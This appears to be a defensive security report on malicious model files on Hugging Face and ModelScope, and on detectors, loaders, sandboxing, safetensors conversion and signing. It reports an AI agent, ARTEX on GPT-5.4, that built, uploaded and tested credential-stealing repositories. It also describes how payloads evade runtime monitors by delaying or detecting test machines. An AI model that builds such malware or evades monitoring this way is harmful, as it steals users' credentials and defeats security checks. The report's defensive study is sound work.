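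*Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on Pluto Security's findings, describes 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts. The first repositories appeared in September. The uploader presented them as small test versions of Alibaba's language model Qwen2 and seems to have been targeting people who run models on servers with powerful graphics processors, which are also good at mining cryptocurrency.

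The most popular repository contained a script but no model. The script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a system process, restarted it if it stopped and removed any rival miners. Some versions also opened a reverse shell. The script ran before the library tried to load any weights, so it had compromised the victim's computer before the missing model could cause an error.

Hugging Face's automatic checks did not detect the threat. Antipov explains that the scanners from Protect AI and JFrog looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and did not recognise harmful behaviour in ordinary Python code. Such behaviour is hard for any scanner to identify, since a legitimate installation script may also download programs and start processes.

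The repository had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, but Pluto Security's researchers warned that this was not the number of infected servers. Still, the evidence of actual infections is better than in the Malspark case. The attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in cryptocurrency, and the researchers saw nine machines, apparently in one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed.

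Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese model hub, deleted the accounts connected with the first wave, but 19 new repositories from the campaign appeared within days. A later version of the script could break out of a container, an isolated environment that many companies use to run software, and take control of the server hosting it.

### An AI agent that published malicious repositories

On 24 November 2026, JFrog reported a campaign and said it had high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested it. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the findings. The agent was ARTEX, a cyberattack system running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Two weeks earlier, *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates* (Ofonagoro, 2026) had covered the security company Check Point's research on criminals using ARTEX agents for theft.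 Nobody has identified who directed the agent in JFrog's case.

The agent's first repository claimed to hold a version of Llama but contained a program for stealing passwords and access keys. There were three ways to set it off:

- Python files in the repository ran if the user had turned on `trust_remote_code`.
- Two malicious pickles ran if the user had an old version of PyTorch or had turned off `weights_only`.
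- The chat template tried to break out of its engine. The sandbox in Hugging Face's Transformers library blocks this, but some servers process templates without one.

Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine, apparently as a test. It stole the agent's OpenAI access key and a database password and posted them to Hugging Face, where JFrog's researchers found them.

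Five hours later, the same account published a second malicious model under a new name. This one contained only code, with no weights or pickles, so pickle scanners had nothing to examine and Hugging Face displayed no warning. Between the two uploads, the agent created nine malformed repositories to probe how a library loads tokenizers, which split text into tokens. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. JFrog found no data from a real victim.

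The program sent what it stole to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. A company that lets its servers contact only approved sites would probably have approved Hugging Face, because the servers download models from it. To block the theft, the company would need a narrower rule that lets the servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it.

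## Defences and what each one can establish

Unlike a denylist, some defences don't depend on knowing in advance what is dangerous. A loader can permit only the functions a particular model needs. A monitor can record what the computer does while a model runs. Users can load the model where it can do little damage, copy its numbers into a file that holds no code, or check who published it.

### PickleBall: a policy for each library

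PyTorch's `weights_only` applies one list of permitted functions to every model, so it refuses models from libraries that save their own classes. PickleBall, which Kellas and colleagues published in August 2025, works out a separate list for each library. A harmless pickle needs only the functions that rebuild one of the library's model objects, and the library's source code largely shows which functions those are.

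The user gives PickleBall the source code and the name of the model's class. PickleBall puts that class in a queue and applies one of two rules to each class it takes out:

- If the class has a `__reduce__` method, the function that the method returns goes on two lists, one of permitted imports and one of permitted calls. The types of that function's arguments join the queue.
- If not, the class itself goes on the list of permitted imports. Its subclasses and the types of its attributes join the queue.

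Suppose a toy library has a class `Model` with one attribute, a `Tensor`, and `Tensor` has a `__reduce__` method that returns the function `read_weights`.

| Class examined | What PickleBall finds | Added to permitted imports | Added to permitted calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Model` | No `__reduce__`, and an attribute of type `Tensor` | `Model` | Nothing |
| `Tensor` | A `__reduce__` that returns `read_weights` | `read_weights` | `read_weights` |

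The queue is now empty and the policy is complete. A pickle may create a `Model` and call `read_weights`, but it may not call anything else.

The list of calls is usually much shorter than the list of imports. For YOLOv11, a popular image-recognition library, PickleBall permitted 1,816 imports but only 61 calls. The shorter list matters because Python doesn't require programmers to declare types, so the analysis sometimes relies on guesses and permits more imports than a model needs.

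PickleBall enforces the policy with a modified Python unpickler. When a pickle names a function outside the policy, the unpickler creates an inert placeholder and continues loading. It raises a security error only if something later calls or uses the placeholder. A harmless model can therefore load even if the analysis missed a class, such as one that stores old training settings. The unpickler also stops a pickle from changing a function's recorded name, because that could disguise a permitted import as a permitted call.

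### PickleBall's results and the objections to it

Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. Two earlier scanning projects had found 82 of the malicious files on Hugging Face, and the researchers built the other two to get past scanners. They counted a harmless model as loaded only if it made the same prediction as when Python's ordinary unpickler loaded it.

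In this test, PickleBall and `weights_only` both blocked all 84 malicious models, but PickleBall loaded 201 of the harmless ones (79.8%), while `weights_only` loaded only 157 (62.3%). PickleBall's whole gain came from four libraries, including flair, where it loaded 17 of 18 models and `weights_only` loaded none.

The 51 harmless models that failed give a false positive rate of 20.2%, which is high for a tool meant to replace the normal loader. Of these, 44 came from YOLOv5 and YOLOv11, where the main cause was inconsistent naming. For example, a policy might permit `yolov5.models.common.Conv` while the model file listed the same function as `models.common.Conv`. Fixing the naming could remove most of the false alarms in this collection, though other libraries may have different problems.

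The other common objection is that setup takes manual work. The researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand, changing about ten to 100 lines in each, because their analysis software could not read some newer Python features. Pradhan and colleagues left PickleBall out of their tests of ShadowPickle because someone has to supply the source code and class name for each library, which they considered impractical for a hub with millions of models.

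The objection is weaker for an individual user, who normally knows which library a model needs. Kellas and colleagues suggest that library maintainers generate a policy for each release and distribute it with the library. Generating a policy took a median of 14 seconds, and enforcing it added a median of 1.75% to the time spent unpickling.

None of the 84 malicious files was designed to defeat PickleBall. An attacker who knew the policy might do harm by calling permitted functions in an unexpected order or with unexpected arguments. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack but did not rule one out. PickleBall also approves functions by name and assumes that the installed libraries are genuine, so it would probably not stop ShadowPickle's overwritten `OrderedDict`.

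### ModelTracer and the record of system calls

A program must make a request to the operating system, known as a system call, to open a file, start another program or connect to the internet. An attacker can hide a forbidden function behind a gadget or an unusual archive, but code that steals a password still has to read the file containing it and send the contents somewhere. Runtime detectors look for those actions.

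ModelTracer loads a model and records the Python functions that run and the system calls they make. It raises an alert for four system calls. One starts a program, two create a network connection and one changes a file's permissions. This is still a denylist, though a list of actions is far shorter than a list of Python functions. On PickleBall's test files, ModelTracer flagged none of the harmless models but missed 40 of the 84 malicious ones. Kellas and colleagues attribute the misses to the short list, which doesn't cover attacks that only read or write files.

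ModelTracer looks less accurate on a real hub. According to Pradhan and colleagues, its developers scanned 12,793 models and found 14 malicious ones. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) reports that 84% of the models ModelTracer flagged were false alarms. If both figures describe the same scan, ModelTracer flagged about 88 models, of which about 74 were harmless. Its false positive rate would then be only about 0.6%, even though most of its alarms were false.

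### Learning what normal loading looks like

*Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors* (Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun, 2026) presents DynaHug, a tool that learns from harmless models and flags whatever differs from them, instead of using a list. DynaHug first groups models by task, such as generating or classifying text, because models that do the same job should behave alike. It then loads each model in a container and counts how often the model makes each kind of system call. Finally, it trains a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal examples without needing any malicious ones.

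The tool caught 83% of the malicious files using only a record of which calls had occurred, and 99% when it also used the number of times each call occurred.

DynaHug did best on text-generation models, where it flagged one of 2,025 harmless files. It flagged 28 of 2,004 (1.4%) for text classification and 18 of 2,017 (0.9%) for feature extraction, which turns text into lists of numbers. It caught more than 99% of the malicious files in each group, but the researchers had made nearly all of these by adding known payloads to harmless models. The three groups included only 46 real malicious files, and DynaHug missed four.

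DynaHug's false positive rate also varied with the sample. It was 0.05% in the main test and 2% in a smaller one, where DynaHug flagged four of 200 harmless text-generation models.

Ali and Case then ran DynaHug on PickleBall's test files, and it flagged all 336, harmless and malicious alike. They explain that they used a version trained on text-generation models, which classified models from other tasks and libraries as abnormal. The computer they used may also have contributed. Nambiar and colleagues warn that recorded system calls vary with the software environment and hardware, so a boundary learned on one machine may not hold on another. DynaHug's users would probably need to retrain it on their own systems for each task.

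### ModelShield and sequences of actions

Ali and Case's own detector, ModelShield, looks for harmful sequences of actions. For example, it raises an alarm if a process reads a private key, connects to an outside address and then sends roughly as much data as it has just read. Reading the key or connecting to the internet is not enough by itself. ModelShield has 195 such patterns, covering theft, cryptocurrency mining, ransomware and other attacks.

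It is difficult to work out which actions the model caused, because loading a PyTorch file can produce thousands of system calls, most of which come from PyTorch itself. ModelShield labels each call to the machine-learning library and passes the label to every thread and process the call starts, so it can trace a connection back to the model that triggered it. It also runs the model on a suitable generated input, such as a random image. ModelTracer and DynaHug stop once the model has loaded, so they would miss TensorAbuse.

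The table compares the three detectors. Nambiar and colleagues made most of the malicious files in the task rows.

| Detector | Test files | Malicious files caught | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelTracer | PickleBall's collection | 44 of 84 | 0 of 252 |
| ModelTracer | Text generation | 1,760 of 2,025 | 0 of 2,025 |
| DynaHug | Text generation | 2,011 of 2,025 | 1 of 2,025 |
| DynaHug | Text classification | 1,989 of 2,004 | 28 of 2,004 |
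| DynaHug | Feature extraction | 2,007 of 2,017 | 18 of 2,017 |
| DynaHug | PickleBall's collection | 84 of 84 | 252 of 252 |
| ModelShield | PickleBall's collection | 47 of 84 | 0 of 252 |

Ali and Case examined each of the 37 files that ModelShield missed and found that 28 could not have done harm. Of these, 23 ran without doing anything harmful, in most cases just printing a message, one contained no payload, and four had faults such as a typing error or a missing file. The other nine needed Windows or software that was not installed. Excluding the 28 harmless files, ModelShield caught 47 of 56, or 84%. It caught five more once the researchers had installed the missing software.

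PickleBall and ModelShield in effect measure different things. PickleBall blocks a file that prints a message because no model needs to do that to load, while ModelShield passes it because printing is harmless. A user deciding whether to trust a publisher might prefer PickleBall's stricter rule, since a model that prints an unexpected message could just as easily have run something worse.

ModelShield also detected 29 samples of published evasion methods, including gadgets, compressed archives and TensorAbuse. Each static scanner tested alongside it missed some. The gadget and archive samples all carried a payload that the researchers chose for its visible behaviour, so the result shows that the disguises did not work against ModelShield, but it is little evidence of how well ModelShield detects quieter payloads.

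### What ModelShield found on public hubs

Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face, ModelScope and Kaggle between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. Most appear to have been tests or demonstrations, but two were real malware.

One of the two was labelled as a version of Qwen2, whose weights should have taken up about 300 megabytes. Its model file was 10.2 kilobytes and opened a reverse shell. The attacker had saved the file in PyTorch's old tar-based format, one of the loading paths that Liu and colleagues had shown scanners miss. Ali and Case believe this is the first documented case of an attacker using that path. The file had 108 downloads in three days, and Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged it in that time.

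Static scanners caught between 29% and 93% of the 41 models. This comparison favours ModelShield, which by definition caught all of them. For a fairer check, Ali and Case ran four static scanners on 10,000 of the models and inspected everything that any of them flagged. Eight models were malicious, and ModelShield had found five. Of the three it missed, two crashed before their payloads could run, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing with it.

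RE-MOAT, the tool with which Digregorio and colleagues caught the four TensorAbuse attacks, has a list of the actions that each stage of a model's use should require and reports any others, so it does not need a new pattern for each new attack. The researchers tested it on 77,974 models from Hugging Face and 334 from an earlier collection. They were looking for attacks that compromise the computer, and observed no false alarms and no missed attacks of that kind.

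### Payloads that wait or detect a test

A runtime detector observes only what happens during the test. A payload could wait for a certain date, input or file before acting. ModelShield stops examining a model after 300 seconds, so a payload that slept for an hour would run only after the test had ended. Longer tests would help a little, but the attacker can lengthen the delay with no extra effort, while the hub would need more computing time for every model.

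A payload can also check for signs of a test environment and do nothing if it finds them. One ShadowPickle sample checks whether it is running on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that many scanners use, and ModelTracer did not detect this sample. DynaHug's design assumes that attackers do not try to evade monitoring. ModelShield monitors from inside the operating system's kernel, where an ordinary program cannot see it, but a payload might still detect the virtual machine, the made-up input or the absence of a user's files.

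Hubs can make a test machine look more like a real one, for example by adding documents and a browsing history. A company could also keep a detector running while it uses the model for real work. That would catch a delayed attack when it happened, but the attack would already be running on a computer the company cares about.

Poisoned chat templates, and graph backdoors made only of arithmetic, produce no suspicious system calls at all.

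### False alarms on a hub of three million repositories

Malicious models are so rare that even a small false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Let `m` be the number of malicious files, `h` the number of harmless ones, `r` the share of malicious files that a check catches and `f` its false positive rate. The share of alarms that are correct is

`rm / (rm + fh)`

In the ShadowPickle tests, PyTorch's restricted loader refused 54 of 3,000 harmless models, so `f` is 1.8%. Düzgün's scan for Malspark covered about 3.27 million repositories and found five malicious ones. Suppose a check with that false positive rate ran on all of them and caught all five. It would raise

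`0.018 × 3,270,000 ≈ 59,000`

false alarms, or nearly 12,000 for every correct one. If a reviewer needed ten minutes to clear each alarm, the work would take almost 10,000 hours, or about five years for one person working full time.

The two samples differ, so the calculation shows only the scale of the problem. The 3,000 models were popular text generators in pickle format, while the 3.27 million repositories held models of every kind, many of them without pickle files. The five malicious models were GGUF files, which PyTorch's loader does not read.

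Ali and Case's check of 10,000 models avoids this mismatch because both numbers come from the same files. The four static scanners together flagged 565 models, of which eight were malicious and the other 98.6% were harmless. Protect AI's count of 51,700 flagged models is harder to interpret. The company had examined more than four million models, according to The Next Web (2026), so it flagged roughly 1.3%. If malicious models are anywhere near as rare as Ali and Case's results suggest, most of those it flagged were harmless.

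If a test on `n` harmless files produces no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about `3/n`, at the usual 95% confidence level. For ModelShield's 252 files, that upper limit is 1.2%, or about 39,000 false alarms on the whole hub. For RE-MOAT's 77,974 files, it is 0.004%, or about 126 false alarms. Both limits assume that the tested files resemble the rest of the hub, but PickleBall's collection, with its 16 libraries, probably does not.

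A hub can reduce the work by running a second check on the models that the first one flags. ModelShield averages about 18 seconds per model, so it could examine the 565 flagged models in under three hours on one machine. However, it missed three of the eight malicious models, so relying on it would let those three through. Ali and Case recommend combining static and runtime checks, but a hub still has to decide what to do when they disagree.

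A false positive rate of 1.8% can be unworkable in a hub's scanner but acceptable in a loader, because false alarms are much less of a burden on an individual. Someone who loads one model a week would have about one safe model refused a year and could often choose another.

### Isolation

With isolation, or sandboxing, the user assumes the model may be malicious and runs it where an attack can do little damage. This produces no false alarms because it doesn't require deciding whether the file is malicious. Ali and Case note that TensorFlow's developers recommend isolation for untrusted models.

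The protection an isolated environment gives depends on what it contains and what it can reach. A useful one holds no passwords or access keys, can read the model but not the user's other files, and has no internet connection. The ARTEX agent's program would have found nothing to steal there and no way to send data out. A limit on time and processor use would restrict a cryptocurrency miner, and deleting the environment afterwards would remove anything the model had installed.

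A container is the most common choice because it starts quickly and uses little memory, but it shares the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system. A later version of the mining script that Pluto Security found could break out of a container. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so to escape it an attacker would normally need a flaw in the software that runs it. A separate physical computer with no network connection offers more protection but costs more.

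Isolation does not protect against harmful output from the model, because output has to leave the environment to be useful. The Mir2k models could have run in a perfect sandbox and still shown the user a line of commands to paste into a terminal. A coding agent is harder to isolate because it needs access to files and programs to work. Its owner has to decide which files and programs it could damage without serious loss.

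### Conversion to safetensors on a separate machine

Isolation is more practical for a single task than for permanent use. One such task is to extract the numbers from an untrusted pickle and discard everything else:

1. Copy the pickle to an isolated machine that holds nothing of value.
2. Load it there, with `weights_only` on if the model allows it.
3. Write the tensors to a safetensors file.
4. Copy only that file to the working computer, and delete the isolated machine.
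5. On the working computer, build the model from a trusted library and load the numbers into it with the safetensors loader.

Malicious code in the pickle may run in the second step, but only on a machine that is about to be discarded. The code could also tamper with the third step and write something other than a safetensors file. The last step therefore has to use the safetensors loader itself, which rejects a file that breaks the format's rules. A more flexible loader might detect that the file is a pickle and run it.

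Conversion also removes any operations added to a graph. It removes a poisoned chat template too, if the user gets a clean one from the original developer. Digregorio and colleagues point out that when only weights are shared, users must still trust whoever supplies the architecture, any custom layers and the code that prepares the input.

Some models are hard to convert to safetensors because their pickles contain more than tensors. A repository that offers safetensors may also contain pickles. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with an extra pickle file recording the training settings. Users rarely need that file and can avoid it by downloading only the safetensors file and a few text files.

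A backdoor in the weights survives conversion unchanged.

### Signatures

A digital signature can show who published a model and that nobody has changed it since. The publisher lists a hash of each file in a short document and signs it. A user recalculates the hashes and checks the signature. If an attacker has altered even one byte of the weights, the graph or the chat template, the check fails.

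The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025. NVIDIA has since used it to sign the models in its catalogue. Model signing helps only if publishers sign their releases and users' software checks the signatures, so its benefit depends on how widely publishers and hubs adopt it.

Signatures address impersonation and tampering. The uploader of the fake Privacy Filter repository that HiddenLayer found could not have produced OpenAI's signature, but a user would have noticed that it was missing only if they had expected one. The uploader could still have added a valid signature under the name "Open-OSS". Software that shows "valid signature" without the signer's name could make such a repository look more trustworthy than it is.

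A valid signature also does not mean that a model is harmless. Mir2k could have signed its models when it uploaded them and again after adding the poisoned templates. A well-known publisher might unknowingly sign a backdoored model. If an attacker steals the publisher's key, the signature no longer identifies the publisher.

Converting a model changes the file, so the original signature no longer applies. Whoever converts it can sign the new version, but a signature from an unknown volunteer provides little information about the model.

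### The defences and the three questions

The table shows what these defences, along with static scanning and graph comparison, can establish about each of the three ways a file can be unsafe, assuming the loading software has no undiscovered flaws.

| Defence | Can loading the file run an attacker's code? | Has someone added logic to the graph or chat template? | Do the weights behave as the publisher says? |
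|---|---|---|---|
| Static scanner | Finds known dangerous functions and misses others | Finds some cases, with special rules | Does not check |
| `weights_only` or PickleBall | Blocks functions that are not permitted, for pickle files | Does not check | Does not check |
| Runtime detector | Finds harmful actions that occur during the test | Finds only logic that uses files, programs or the network | Does not check |
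| Isolation | Allows the code to run but limits the damage | Does not check | Does not check |
| Conversion to safetensors | No, once the conversion is complete | Removes it, if the graph and template come from a trusted source | Keeps the weights as they are |
| Comparison with a trusted graph | Does not check | Finds changes to the graph but not the template | Does not check |
| Signature | Only as trustworthy as the signer | Rules out changes after signing | Rules out changes after signing |
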